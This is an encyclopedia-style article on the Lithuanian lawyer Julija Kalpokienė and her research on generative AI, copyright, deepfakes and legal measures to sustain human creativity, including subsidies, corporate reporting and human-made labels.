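# Julija Kalpokienė: legal career and work on artificial intelligence

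## Education, legal practice and posts at Vytautas Magnus University

Julija Kalpokienė is a Lithuanian lawyer who teaches and does research at the Faculty of Law of Vytautas Magnus University (VMU) in Kaunas. Most of her work concerns how artificial intelligence affects laws written with humans in mind, especially copyright. In *Law, Human Creativity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that copyright, state funding and tax rules no longer give people enough incentive to create, and proposes other legal means of encouraging creativity. She has also written with Ignas Kalpokas on deepfakes and human-centred law, and took part in a group study of cultural values in GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Her English-language publications often spell her surname Kalpokiene, without the accent.

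Kalpokienė focuses mainly on a harm that AI can cause without malfunctioning or being misused, whereas people who study AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions through which societies steer AI) often concentrate on those two problems. A publisher who generates an illustration instead of commissioning one may break no law, and the software may work as its makers intended, but an illustrator still loses a fee. In a June 2023 Alkas.lt interview, *J. Kalpokienė: būtina diskutuoti apie dirbtinio proto (DI) reguliavimą* ("it is necessary to discuss the regulation of AI"), she said that buyers can now generate creative work without going to the people who make it, which affects those people's chance of earning a living from it. Whether the law should respond, and with which instruments, is a question for lawyers as much as for engineers.

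### Studies in England and legal practice

Kalpokienė took her first law degrees in England. The staff page of the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, where she later worked, lists an LLB (bachelor's degree) in English Law from the University of Salford and an LLM (master's) in Public International Law, the law governing relations between states, from the University of Nottingham. Her master's dissertation was on the regulation of cyberspace, which is difficult because web pages and messages cross national borders, where a state's authority mostly stops.

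She has worked in law firms since 2014, in Nottingham until 2015 and in Kaunas from 2016. Her Vytautas Magnus University staff profile, *Kalpokienė, Julija*, lists her fields as dispute resolution, intellectual property, and data protection and privacy, mostly for commercial clients. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's page on her also lists cross-border commercial disputes and more than seven years of commercial practice. The page is undated, but if those years are counted from 2014, it dates from 2021 or later.

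In this work she was likely to encounter early the questions AI now raises about who owns a text or an image and what a company may do with the personal data it holds, although none of it was AI law, which few firms offered as a speciality at the time. The emphasis had moved by late 2024, when the University of Strathclyde's *Law, Human Creativity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for a launch of her book in Glasgow on 11 December, introduced her as a practising lawyer, qualified in Lithuania, who specialised in intellectual property and regulatory matters related to technology.

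Kalpokienė has been vice-chair of the Kaunas chapter of the Lithuanian Young Bar Association and a member of its information committee. Her Vytautas Magnus University profile lists both roles as current, but it still describes her as a doctoral student, so the roles date from before her doctorate and may since have ended. It also lists very good English, good German and some French and Arabic alongside her native Lithuanian.

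### The doctorate

Kalpokienė began doctoral research at VMU's Faculty of Law in 2020 while continuing to practise. Vytautas Magnus University's *Doctoral dissertations in progress* lists her topic as "Challenges to copyright protection posed by artificial intelligence-based technologies". Her supervisor was Julija Kiršienė. According to Vytautas Magnus University's *Kiršienė, Julija*, Kiršienė took a first degree in economics and then a master's in law at VMU, earned a doctorate in law in 2003 after doctoral studies in civil law at Mykolas Romeris University, and has been a professor in VMU's Department of Private Law since 2010.

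Kalpokienė registered her topic in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generated text to a mass public, in November 2022. She told Alkas.lt that in 2020 she met a good deal of scepticism about using AI for creative work, and that people did not then see it as a serious threat to human creativity and skill. She was most surprised during her research by how fast this changed once DALL-E (OpenAI's image generator), ChatGPT and similar tools appeared and anyone could use them on a phone without much investment. The account of the scepticism is her own recollection, but the faculty's 2020 entry confirms that she chose the subject before it was fashionable.

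Her dissertation topic also changed as she worked on it, and by June 2023 it had a new title, which translates as "Legal measures to encourage human creativity in the era of artificial intelligence". The earlier title presented copyright as under threat, while the new one focuses on people who create, with copyright as one of several legal tools that might help them. She told Alkas.lt that she aimed to propose measures, such as financial incentives, that would preserve creators' skills or slow a possible fall in their number. She also presented the research in a VMU contest for doctoral students, which was meant to show the university's newest work by young scholars.

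Routledge published Kalpokienė's book on 12 June 2024. *Teisė, žmonių kūrybiškumas ir generatyvinis dirbtinis intelektas*, an entry in Vytautas Magnus University's research records, has the Lithuanian form of the book's title and describes the research through the monograph. Kalpokienė was still working on her dissertation in June 2023, but the University of Strathclyde called her "Dr Kalpokienė" in the December 2024 notice. If Strathclyde used "Dr" correctly, VMU awarded the doctorate between those dates.

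### The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network

During her doctorate, in 2021 and 2022, Kalpokienė was a Young Professional at the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, a non-profit organisation with its secretariat in Paris. Bertrand de La Chapelle, a former French diplomat, and Paul Fehlinger founded it in 2012 to address a problem close to that of her master's dissertation. Each country has its own law, but much online activity involves several countries at once. A post may be legal where its author wrote it and criminal where someone reads it, while the company that stores it is subject to the courts of a third country. If every state simply enforces its own rules, the same company may receive contradictory orders, or the internet may split along national lines.

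The organisation has no power to make law. Its method is to bring governments, internet companies, technical bodies, civil society groups and universities into standing working groups, which draft norms and procedures that the participants can then adopt. It held global conferences in Paris in 2016, Ottawa in 2018 and Berlin in 2019, and divides its work into three programmes:

- **Data:** how police can lawfully obtain evidence that a company holds abroad without undoing the protection of privacy.
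- **Content:** how to handle material that people can see everywhere when national laws differ on what is legal.
- **Domains:** when, if ever, it is right to enforce a national law through the domain name system, the directory that connects web addresses to the machines behind them.

Kalpokienė worked across all three, with the directors and the manager of the policy programmes. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's staff page lists her as a Policy Consultant, but the biography below that title still calls her a Young Professional. Most likely, she moved from one role to the other and nobody updated the biography.

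In 2023, Kalpokienė told Alkas.lt that AI and other digital technologies often cross national borders, so national or even regional regulation may not achieve its intended results. She said that a state that regulates too quickly and too strictly can slow or forbid a technology's development and fall behind places with looser rules, while waiting may allow damage to human rights or new inequalities to take hold first. Law-making is slow in any case. She did not offer a formula for when to regulate, but recommended setting out the dangers and opportunities, asking which instruments are available, and choosing those with the fewest bad effects on society, human rights and the market.

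This is a cautious position, and it leaves to public debate the hard question of how much competitiveness a state should give up for how much protection. When she gave the interview, the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. She said it was meant to set rules for the ethical development of AI centred on people. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so the Union did move before others, though this did not settle whether it had moved too soon.

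### Teaching and policy work

Her teaching at Vytautas Magnus University grew out of her legal practice. The university's profile from her doctoral years lists her as co-teacher of a technology law course. By December 2024 she was a junior research fellow and lecturer, teaching Technology Law, Intellectual Property Law and Introduction to AI. The author's note to the June 2024 book lists the same research post and subjects. The University of Strathclyde also mentioned her policy work on internet governance (the rules and institutions for running the shared parts of the network) and AI in education.

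Kalpokienė told Alkas.lt that workers who fear for their jobs should begin by learning how AI works, what it is good for and where it fails, and that schools should teach pupils the same, since they will be the ones using it. She did not expect AI to push people out of the labour market altogether. She argued that technologies had changed the skills employers want many times before, and gave as a new example the demand for people who can phrase instructions to AI tools well. Her own research brings out a limit to this historical argument. New kinds of work elsewhere in the economy are little help to a composer who no longer gets commissions, and a skill that no longer earns money may disappear even if total employment holds.

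### Generative AI, authorship and the legal subject

Kalpokienė's work on AI and law deals with generative AI, which is software trained on large collections of existing material to produce new text, images, sound or video. During training, the software adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until it reproduces the patterns in the collection. A user then types an instruction and receives something that fits those patterns but is not usually a copy of any one item. This raises the legal questions of whether developers may train on other people's works and whether anyone owns the output. Kalpokienė's book is mainly about how the output affects the people who used to make such material themselves.

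Copyright is an author's right to control the copying, sale and performance of a work for a limited time. In the European Union, it usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. One common economic justification is that copying a work costs much less than creating it, so few people could afford to create without such a right. Copyright covers the particular expression but not ideas or styles. A songwriter can take legal action against someone who copies her song, but generally not against someone who produces a different song in the same style, whether by composing it or by generating it with software.

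Most copyright systems also have a human authorship requirement, which limits protection to works with a human creator. In the European Union, it follows from the Court of Justice's 2009 *Infopaq* judgment, which defined originality as the "author's own intellectual creation". In the United Kingdom, where Kalpokienė trained, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works with no human author and treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for their creation as the author. Where the requirement does apply, anyone may copy a purely machine-made picture. This gives human authors some advantage, because a client who needs exclusive rights has a reason to hire a person, but it helps them little when the client only wants inexpensive background music. Mixed cases are harder because courts have to decide how much human selection, editing and rearrangement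 of the software's output is enough.

A legal subject is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, such as a person or a company. A company has no mind or feelings, yet it can own a building, sign a contract and lose a lawsuit, because legislators found it convenient to give companies this status. In principle they could do the same for AI systems, which the law now treats as property. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, but the Commission did not propose one. Even a legal subject may not qualify as an author. In most of continental Europe a company can buy a novelist's copyright but cannot be the author of the novel, so a law that let AI systems own property would not by itself make them authors.

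## Work with Ignas Kalpokas on deepfakes and human-centred law

Ignas Kalpokas is an associate professor and senior researcher at Vytautas Magnus University who works on political communication, fake news and media theory. He completed his PhD at the University of Nottingham in 2015 and leads VMU's master's programme in Future Media and Journalism. His joint publications with Kalpokienė include:

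- *Deepfakes: A Realistic Assessment of Potentials, Risks, and Policy Regulation* (2022), an 87-page book that Springer published on 17 February 2022.
- "Creative encounters of a posthuman kind" (2023), an article in the journal *Technology in Society* on anthropocentric law, AI and art.
- *Intelligent and Autonomous* (2023), a collection of essays that they edited and Brill published on 28 September 2023.
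- *Societies at an AI Crossroads* (2025), a book that Routledge published on 10 November 2025, with a free online edition.

Kalpokas and Kalpokienė also wrote chapters for the Brill collection. It is about a mismatch between what people value and the values inherent in the technology around them. For instance, software that ranks posts by how long people look at them puts attention above accuracy, whether or not its users would choose that. The contributors come from law, politics, philosophy and communication studies, and the editors chose not to force their answers into a single theory.

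### The argument of *Deepfakes*

A deepfake is computer-generated media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, or a person who does not exist. The book's technical chapter starts with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are pairs of programs trained against each other. One program generates pictures and the other distinguishes them from real photographs. Whenever the second program detects a generated picture, the first adjusts, until the second does little better than chance.

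Kalpokas and Kalpokiene accept that deepfakes pose an obvious threat of manipulation, but they criticize journalists and academics for responding with alarmism. They discuss the technology's uses as well as its dangers.

Kalpokienė and Kalpokas put chapters on disinformation and human susceptibility to manipulation before the one on how deepfakes work. The account of susceptibility then serves as background for judging actual and likely uses. People believe false stories that suit their loyalties or that they have heard many times, as well as those that look real. A crude forgery can exploit those habits, and so can a genuine photograph with a false caption. Greater realism therefore does not by itself justify alarm, and the threat depends on how much a deepfake adds to the tricks already available.

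In politics, deepfake video may add little to the persuasiveness of a false story. In an experiment with American participants, published in 2025, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found that deepfake videos of invented political scandals persuaded many viewers, but no more than the same stories did as text headlines or audio recordings.

The chapter on alarmism places the debate between two conditions, "infodemic" and "epistemic anarchy". During the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization used "infodemic" for a flood of true and false information that makes reliable guidance hard to find. Epistemic anarchy suggests something worse, a society with no shared way of settling what happened, where a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Such a denial requires only that the public knows deepfakes exist. Alarm can therefore add to the damage, because people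 who keep hearing that they cannot trust any video will find it easier to reject a genuine one.

Kalpokas and Kalpokienė then discuss creative uses in film, advertising and painting. A studio can make an actor look younger, or match the actor's lips to a dubbed soundtrack, without deceiving anyone. The title of the chapter on art, "I CAN Do It", appears to play on creative adversarial networks, a variant of the GAN that Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues described in 2017. The program that makes pictures is rewarded when a second program classifies a picture as art, and penalised when the second program can assign it to a known style such as Cubism. Training therefore pushes the first program towards pictures that look like art but belong to no established style.

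A ban on the underlying technology would remove these uses along with the harmful ones, so their value matters when deciding how to regulate deepfakes. Kalpokas and Kalpokienė assess deepfakes against the laws then in force and in preparation, in a chapter whose title lists the options for regulation as "public, private, autonomous". At the time, the European Union's main proposal was the draft AI Act of April 2021, which would have required people who published deepfakes to disclose that the material was artificial but would not have banned making it. *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), a report for STOA, the European Parliament's science and technology panel, called the draft an opportunity to reduce some of the risks. It also advised policymakers to look beyond the technology to the people who create deepfakes, the platforms that circulate them, the people they depict and the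 audience. This fits the approach in *Deepfakes*, since regulating software does not change how ready an audience is to believe what it sees.

The last chapter before the conclusion is about posthumanism, a body of philosophy that rejects a sharp line between humans and other beings or machines and denies humans a privileged place. Much of the fear of deepfakes rests on the idea that people used to judge authentic images for themselves, before machines interfered. A posthumanist would doubt that the past was like that. Phones already alter photographs as they take them, and recommendation software already selects much of the news people see. On this view, a deepfake is an extreme case of an existing mixture of human and machine. That may well be right about perception in general, but it offers little comfort to a person whose face appears in a fake.

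### Deepfake harms and laws since 2022

The claim that the alarm was overstated has held up better for political persuasion than for harm to individuals. In 2019 the AI firm Deeptrace found about 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. Nearly all of the pornographic videos used women's faces without consent. Even when viewers know that a sexual deepfake is fake, the woman in it still suffers humiliation and may lose work or friends. An analysis that begins with susceptibility to manipulation is therefore likely to underrate this harm.

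The tools have also become much easier to use. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into the social network X after users used its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. They needed only one photograph and a typed request, while making such pictures once took some skill and many images of the victim.

Fraud does depend on deception, but the fraudster may only have to deceive one employee for an hour. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes. ISACA, a professional association for information security and audit, warns in its article *The Rise of Deepfakes* that even senior professionals can now be fooled and that the usual detection methods are becoming less effective.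 ISACA's members work in the field that sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason for some caution about its warning, but the Arup case shows that the attacks can succeed.

In *Governing Harms from Deepfakes in Crisis Situations*, Tsetsura, Murtuza and colleagues (2025) examined 32 laws, bills and policy documents from the G7 countries, the EU and other international bodies, collected in October and November 2024. They looked for rules that would cover deepfakes in disasters and wars, such as a fake official message sending people into the path of a hurricane or a fake video of a leader declaring war. The documents contained useful principles but had not been designed for such cases and gave no concrete plan for handling them.

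Tsetsura and colleagues mostly describe what deepfakes could do in a crisis, so their work is better evidence of a gap in the law than of harm that has already happened. They base their case on a theory of how risks spread socially, in which a message changes as people pass it on, the changed message alters behaviour, and that behaviour prompts further messages. The theory can also support Kalpokas and Kalpokienė, since exaggerated warnings spread the same way.

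Most of the laws that legislators passed in 2025 go after particular harms and leave the technology legal:

- The United States' Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.
- The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, even if the maker never shares it.
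- Italy's AI law of September 2025 sets a prison term of one to five years for harming someone by spreading deceptive AI-made or AI-altered images, video or audio of them without their consent.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed using copyright law to give people control over realistic imitations of their face and voice.

The final AI Act kept the draft's disclosure approach and set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the duty would apply. Someone who publishes a deepfake must say that it is artificial, but an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work needs only a discreet notice that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. This exception protects the creative uses that Kalpokas and Kalpokienė defend. Disclosure is a weak remedy for the worst harms, because a fraudster will not label a fake and a label on a sexual deepfake does not undo the injury. The criminal laws of 2025 address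 these harms more directly, without treating every deepfake as a threat.

### Law written for human authors

Anthropocentric law assumes that only humans create, decide and matter in their own right. "Creative encounters of a posthuman kind" examines what happens when that law is applied to art made with AI. A recent American case shows how much copyright law relies on this assumption. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and named as its author the software that he said had made it alone. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. The judges noted that the Copyright Act bases the length of protection on the author's lifetime, provides for an author's surviving spouse and children, and requires a signature to transfer ownership. These provisions do not fit software,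 so a court could not broaden the meaning of "author" without affecting the rest of the statute.

Posthumanists object to the view of creation behind such rules. A generated image depends on the person who typed the instruction, the company that trained the software, the many artists whose work was used for training, and the software itself. Applying copyright law means looking for one or more human authors among them, while posthumanists describe the image as the product of all of them together. Kalpokas and Kalpokienė return to the subject in "(Re)locating the Author", a chapter in *Societies at an AI Crossroads*.

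A legislature could accept that description and still choose among several laws. It could name the software as an author, credit the person who directed the software, pay the artists whose work is in the training collection, or leave the image free for anyone to copy. It could also acknowledge that software made a picture without giving the software any rights.

In their 2025 book, Kalpokas and Kalpokienė mainly recommend a way of deciding. For each of several fields, including education, creativity, heritage, work and war, they set the dominant story of progress beside critical alternatives and ask readers to choose between them. In *A Book About Societies at AI Crossroads*, Vytautas Magnus University's announcement of the book, Kalpokas sums this up as "AI is always a decision". He and Kalpokienė show their own preferences by contrasting maximising efficiency with safeguarding plurality,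 and moral blindness with care. But a legislator could not decide from these preferences alone whether an AI system should be able to hold property or sue, a question that comes up in the book's chapter on "AI Persons".

Novelli, Floridi and Sartor observe in *AI as Legal Persons* that EU lawmakers have so far mostly resisted legal personhood for AI. They argue that the debate depends partly on which theory of personhood people start from. People who regard personhood as a single status have to grant an AI system all of it or none, while those who regard it as a cluster of separate rights and duties can imagine a system that holds money to compensate the people it harms but cannot own a copyright or vote.

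### Responsibility and the critique of the AI Act

The most serious objection to treating AI as a legal subject is that people must remain responsible for what it does. Suppose a company's AI agent wrongly cancels thousands of insurance policies. If the agent were a legal subject liable for its own acts, the customers might have to sue the agent, which would own only what the company gave it. The company could keep the profits and leave the agent with the debts. Limited liability already protects investors from a company's debts in a similar way, but a company has human directors whom a court can disqualify or, for some offences, imprison.

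In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) divides the arguments for AI personhood into two kinds. The instrumental arguments are that personhood would make accountability or administration easier, as it does with companies. The inherent arguments are that an AI system might have moral worth or autonomy that deserves recognition. Chesterman finds neither sufficient yet. In the insurance example, the instrumental case is weak at present because customers who can sue the company gain nothing from a second defendant that the company controls and funds.

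The objection is much weaker against posthumanism as a description of how people and machines work together. When Kalpokas and Kalpokienė present AI development as a series of choices, they assume that there are people who make those choices and can answer for the result. This suggests that their position is compatible with keeping liability on people and companies. It does not fully answer the objection, because when a whole society makes a choice, there may be nobody in particular to sue.

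Krištofík (2026), in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that a strict boundary between humans and machines can weaken accountability. He cites research by Francesco Gualdi and Antonio Cordella on AI in courts, which he says found that accountability improved when courts made the software a full part of their procedures and stopped treating it as a tool outside legal reasoning. This is plausible because a court that admits how far it relies on software has a reason to check it. But one can accept this and still hold the judge, the court or the supplier responsible for a wrong decision.

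Krištofík mainly criticises the phrase "human-centric" in EU policy. The expert group that the European Commission set up in 2018 to advise on AI wrote that human beings have a "unique and inalienable moral status". The AI Act promotes "human-centric" AI in its first article but does not define the term. Krištofík argues that both texts set humans against machines from the start, and discuss the natural environment mainly in terms of what it contributes to human life. He quotes Luciano Floridi, a philosopher and member of the expert group, who called the human-centric approach both "anachronistic" and "trivially true". Krištofík also criticises the Act's requirement for human oversight, which he describes as absolute, although the article he cites applies only to high-risk systems.

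Instead of this approach, Krištofík proposes a legal theory that draws on Floridi's information ethics, in which everything that exists as information has some inherent value and no entity ranks above the others in advance. He says this would protect human values more fully and extend protection to the environment. The theory is difficult to apply because regulators mostly deal with conflicts. If a factory's AI system saves energy but exhausts its workers, a theory that starts without a ranking needs another principle to decide which interest should give way. Krištofík does not ask for AI rights and expressly excludes legal personhood and machine consciousness from his argument, so his criticism is compatible with the rule that people are responsible for machines.

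Tzimas (2025) takes the opposing view in *Legal anthropocentrism at crossroads* and wants to preserve human-centred law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives rights to all members of the "human family" without defining it, because its drafters assumed that everyone could recognise a human being. Tzimas warns that blurring the line between human and non-human would also endanger the legal certainty that rests on it. Tzimas and Krištofík disagree less than their titles suggest. Tzimas accepts that many legal systems already treat animals and nature as legal subjects, and his main worry is about beings that technology might make "other-than-human", such as digital copies of the dead, which are not Krištofík's subject.

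They do differ over whether the law should put humans first, and Krištofík's criticism applies to Kalpokienė's own research. He notes that early European work on the risks of AI included concerns about the devaluation of human skills, but objects that these concerns rested on a narrow view of humans as individuals whose income and self-esteem depend on productive work. The illustrators and composers whom Kalpokienė wants the law to encourage closely fit that description.

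## Legal ways to keep people creating: the dissertation and the 2024 book

Kalpokienė's doctoral research, begun in 2020, is about what happens to such people when their work stops paying. Aspiring novelists usually need years of practice, which they often fund with smaller jobs such as advertising copy, magazine articles and translations. If clients can generate that material for almost nothing, fewer people will be able to afford the practice. The skill may then become rare, even though it is legal and readers still admire it.

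Some clients have already switched to AI. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied job advertisements on a large freelancing website. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for work that software could easily take over, such as writing, had fallen 21% relative to those for work that it could not. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer such a survey, but the fall in advertisements makes their answers more credible. These figures don't show how many people have stopped creating. Many people write or paint without pay, so the threat is mainly to creative work as a profession.

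In her 2024 book, *Law, Human Creativity and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Kalpokienė looks for legal ways to encourage people to create, as in her dissertation. The book has 114 pages, and Routledge issued a paperback in May 2026. After a chapter on the challenges and opportunities of AI in the creative industries, she examines copyright and then public subsidy. She finds copyright, subsidy and tax rules inadequate, and goes on to consider corporate responsibility and human-made designations as alternatives. She accepts that AI can also improve what people produce, so she aims to keep humans creating alongside it.

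### Copyright

Copyright costs the state little because readers pay the author. It is valuable as long as readers cannot get the novel, or something close to it, for much less. The cheap substitute used to be a pirated copy, which copyright forbids. An AI-generated thriller in the same style is usually legal, so the novelist's copyright loses market value even though it remains fully in force. The University of Strathclyde stated Kalpokienė's conclusion more cautiously than her publisher did, writing in its notice of the book launch that copyright "may be insufficient" as an incentive.

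The human authorship requirement gives novelists only a limited advantage, because a little human work is enough to secure some copyright protection. *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, a New York State Bar Association article, lists the US Copyright Office's conclusions. With current technology, prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the output for copyright. Copyright does cover any human writing that remains perceptible in the output, and a person's creative selection, arrangement or modification of generated material. A publisher could therefore generate a draft, pay an editor to rewrite it for two weeks and own the copyright in the editor's changes, without paying a novelist who might have spent two years on the book.

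Courts and officials elsewhere are reaching similar conclusions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, Guadamuz surveys China, the United Kingdom and the United States and finds an emerging consensus that copyright does not cover purely autonomous output but may cover work with enough human creative intervention. On this view, generative AI is a tool, much like Photoshop. The British provision for computer-generated works does not fit this consensus well.

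Blaszczyk (2025), in *Posthuman Copyright*, draws a harsher conclusion from the low threshold. He calls human authorship an ideology that the law follows only in name, and argues that the requirement is unlikely to protect authors whether courts interpret it broadly or narrowly. He discusses the appeal court's ruling against Stephen Thaler and the case of Jason Allen, who sued after the Copyright Office refused to register an image he had made with hundreds of prompts. Blaszczyk thinks that the Office, despite its rhetoric, does not intend to hold AI back in any serious way. He argues that copyright has failed authors for over a century and favoured powerful corporations.

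Kalpokienė and Blaszczyk agree that copyright will not keep human authors in work, but Kalpokienė presents this as a problem of the age of AI, while Blaszczyk considers it older. Authors' earnings give some support to Blaszczyk's view. A 2022 survey for ALCS, a British society that collects royalties for writers, found that professional authors earned a median of £7,000 a year from writing, even before ChatGPT was released. If AI has only worsened an old weakness, a reform that returned authors to their position in 2020 would achieve little. This strengthens Kalpokienė's case for looking beyond copyright, but it also means her alternatives must do more than make up for what authors have lost to AI.

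Apraxine (2024), in *EU Copyright Law as a Catalyst of Change*, has more faith in copyright. He argues that the European Union could foster human creativity by building a strong author-centred system, especially in its rules on the use of protected works and on which works qualify for protection. Rules on use could bring authors money when developers train software on their books. A recent American settlement gives an idea of the amounts. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, to settle claims that it had pirated books for training. Pursuit's *Human remixes pay creatives, AI just pays shareholders* calls such recourse essential but argues that it does not address the threat to creators' livelihoods. The settlement supports that judgement, because a single payment of $3,000, which an author may have to share with a publisher,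 does not replace the income from a career, and someone now starting a first novel receives none of it.

### Public subsidy and tax relief

Subsidy moves the cost from readers to taxpayers. The state can pay people to create or let them keep more of what they earn, and Ireland does both. Its tax law exempts the first €50,000 a year that a writer, composer or visual artist earns from qualifying work. In 2022 the Irish government began paying €325 a week to 2,000 artists and arts workers, whom it picked at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants. Recipients spent more time on creative work than a control group. In October 2025 the government announced it would make the scheme permanent.

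In her chapter "Subsidising Humans – Can It Work?", Kalpokienė counts state funding and tax rules among the inadequate mechanisms. The Irish payments suggest that money with few conditions does work for the people who get it, but three-quarters of the eligible applicants got nothing, and a later government can end the payments. Tax relief has a more basic flaw as a response to AI, because it is worth least to the people who have lost the most income. If a composer's income drops from €40,000 to €5,000 because clients now generate their music, an exemption that was valuable before the drop has almost nothing left to exempt.

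A grant also doesn't bring back the composer's clients. It may keep people composing, but for a smaller paying audience and with a committee deciding whose work deserves support. The committee now has to consider whether applicants composed their sample pieces or generated them with AI.

Some copyright scholars, including Martin Senftleben, propose that AI companies pay a levy on generative AI systems, which collecting societies would distribute to human authors or spend on cultural support. The fund would grow as people used more AI, whereas a grants budget depends on public finances. AI companies would probably pass on part of the levy to their customers, some of whom are authors.

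### Human creativity as a corporate responsibility

Companies buy much of the work that is now easiest to generate, including illustrations, advertising copy and music for videos. Kalpokienė's next chapter treats human creativity as part of ESG and CSR. In ESG (environmental, social and governance) reports, companies tell investors about matters such as emissions and how they treat their workers. CSR, or corporate social responsibility, is a broader term for what a company does for society beyond its legal duties.

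Suppose a bank spends €200,000 a year on illustration and design. A reporting rule might require it to publish how much of that went to human creators and how much human work it had replaced with software. Investors or customers who cared could then pressure the bank. The money for illustrators would come from the bank's design budget, and no public body would have to judge anyone's art.

In *Personalism in Generative AI deployment*, Fioravante and Vaccaro write that managers are under pressure to adopt generative AI quickly for efficiency but must also make sure they use it ethically. They note that organisations that adopt it can either boost or hinder human creativity. A reporting duty would give ethical use some weight inside the company, but only if somebody outside reads the report and acts on it.

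*The Human Offset*, by the Substack writer charlicohen, proposes a more direct version, in which whoever uses AI in place of human creativity pays an offset that directly funds human creators. Charlicohen has begun an experiment to test it. The proposal is modelled on carbon offsets. Many companies bought carbon offsets that did little to reduce emissions and then advertised themselves as green. A firm could likewise dismiss ten illustrators, sponsor a small prize for young artists and report that it supports human creativity.

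European law has become a weaker basis for this idea since the book appeared. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit compulsory sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover. Most publishers, design agencies and game studios are smaller than that. Even large companies could easily overlook freelancers in their reports, because freelancers are not on the payroll.

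### Human-made designations and consumer protection

Kalpokienė's last proposal relies on people who would pay more for human work if they could recognise it. In her June 2023 interview with Alkas.lt, she suggested a label confirming that a human author had created a work without AI. She also said that people often do not consider that the text they read or the music they hear may not be human work. This happened on a large scale in mid-2025, when The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated "rock band", quietly passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify, according to Polskie Radio's *Why we need a ‘human-made’ label for art and music* (2025).

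Buyers who cannot tell human work from AI-generated work have no reason to pay extra for either, so human authors have to compete with software on price. A trustworthy label would let them charge more to buyers who care about the difference. Leiden Law Blog's *(A)I made it, and you should know!* compares such labels to the controlled designations of origin on French wine and to Fairtrade certification, and cites two existing ones, the "Books by People" label for publishers and the "AI-free" notices that some film-makers put in their opening credits. Because the benefit depends on buyers paying more, a label helps novelists and singers, whose audiences often care who they are, much more than it helps someone who writes product descriptions.

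False claims that a work is human-made harm honest authors as well as buyers. EU consumer law already forbids traders to mislead consumers about a product's main characteristics or to display a quality mark without authorisation. It also allows courts and authorities to demand evidence for factual claims. Since September 2026, EU rules have required labels that promote a product's environmental or social characteristics to be based on a certification scheme with independent monitoring or to come from a public authority. Legislators could apply the same rule to human-made labels.

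### Verifying a novelist's claim

Before designating a novel as written "without AI", a certifier has to decide what that means. The novelist may have used a word processor that corrects grammar with AI and a search engine that used AI to summarise some of the historical research. A strict reading would exclude nearly everyone, so the certifier needs a looser rule, perhaps that a person must have written every sentence apart from spelling and grammar corrections. A novelist who asked a chatbot for the plot could still meet that rule.

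The certifier might next run the manuscript through detection software. Kalpokienė told Alkas.lt that such tools are not completely accurate and that generators improve alongside them and get better at evading them, creating a vicious circle. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 novelists, 100 of whom generated their books, a detector that catches 90% of generated books and wrongly flags 5% of human ones would flag 90 generated books and 45 human ones. A third of the accused authors would be innocent, and ten generated books would get the designation. If better generators cut the detection rate to 60%, 40 generated books would get through, and the 45 honest authors would still be accused.

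Evidence of the writing process is better. The novelist could hand over notes, dated drafts and the file's editing history, and answer questions about why a chapter changed. This takes time that small publishers and first-time authors may not have, and software can also generate drafts. The Leiden Law Blog post describes a deeper difficulty. Copyright law deals with finished works, not with the creative process or the author's inner life. If the law had to certify humanness, someone would have to define it and audit how people create. The post also discusses whether deliberate imperfections could serve as proof, and notes the irony of using machines to check for them.

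In practice certifiers mostly trust authors. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" certification in January 2025. An author registers a book, signs a statement that a human wrote the text, and may then print the Guild's mark on the cover. Spelling and grammar checkers are allowed. Readers can look up certified books in a public database. The Guild owns the mark as a trademark and can take action against anyone who misuses it, but it would need evidence that an author had lied, such as an email or a chatbot phrase left in the text. The scheme should be fairly good at deterring established writers from lying, because they have signed a statement and have reputations to lose, but it will do less to deter someone who publishes dozens of generated books, each under a different invented name.

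### The AI Act's marking duty

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI to mark what it produces. Under Article 50(2), the mark must be machine-readable, so that software can recognise the text, image, sound or video as artificial. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply. The Authors Guild's scheme, by contrast, remains voluntary and puts the burden of proof on the human author.

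Wolters Kluwer's *Can copyright law benefit from the marking requirement of the AI Act?* discusses marking as a possible answer to "copyfraud", in which people claim copyright in output that does not qualify for it. Marks could also help the novelist's certifier. A mark in the manuscript would be strong evidence against the claim, but the absence of one would prove little, because a cheat can retype or paraphrase the text, or use downloadable software with the marking function removed.

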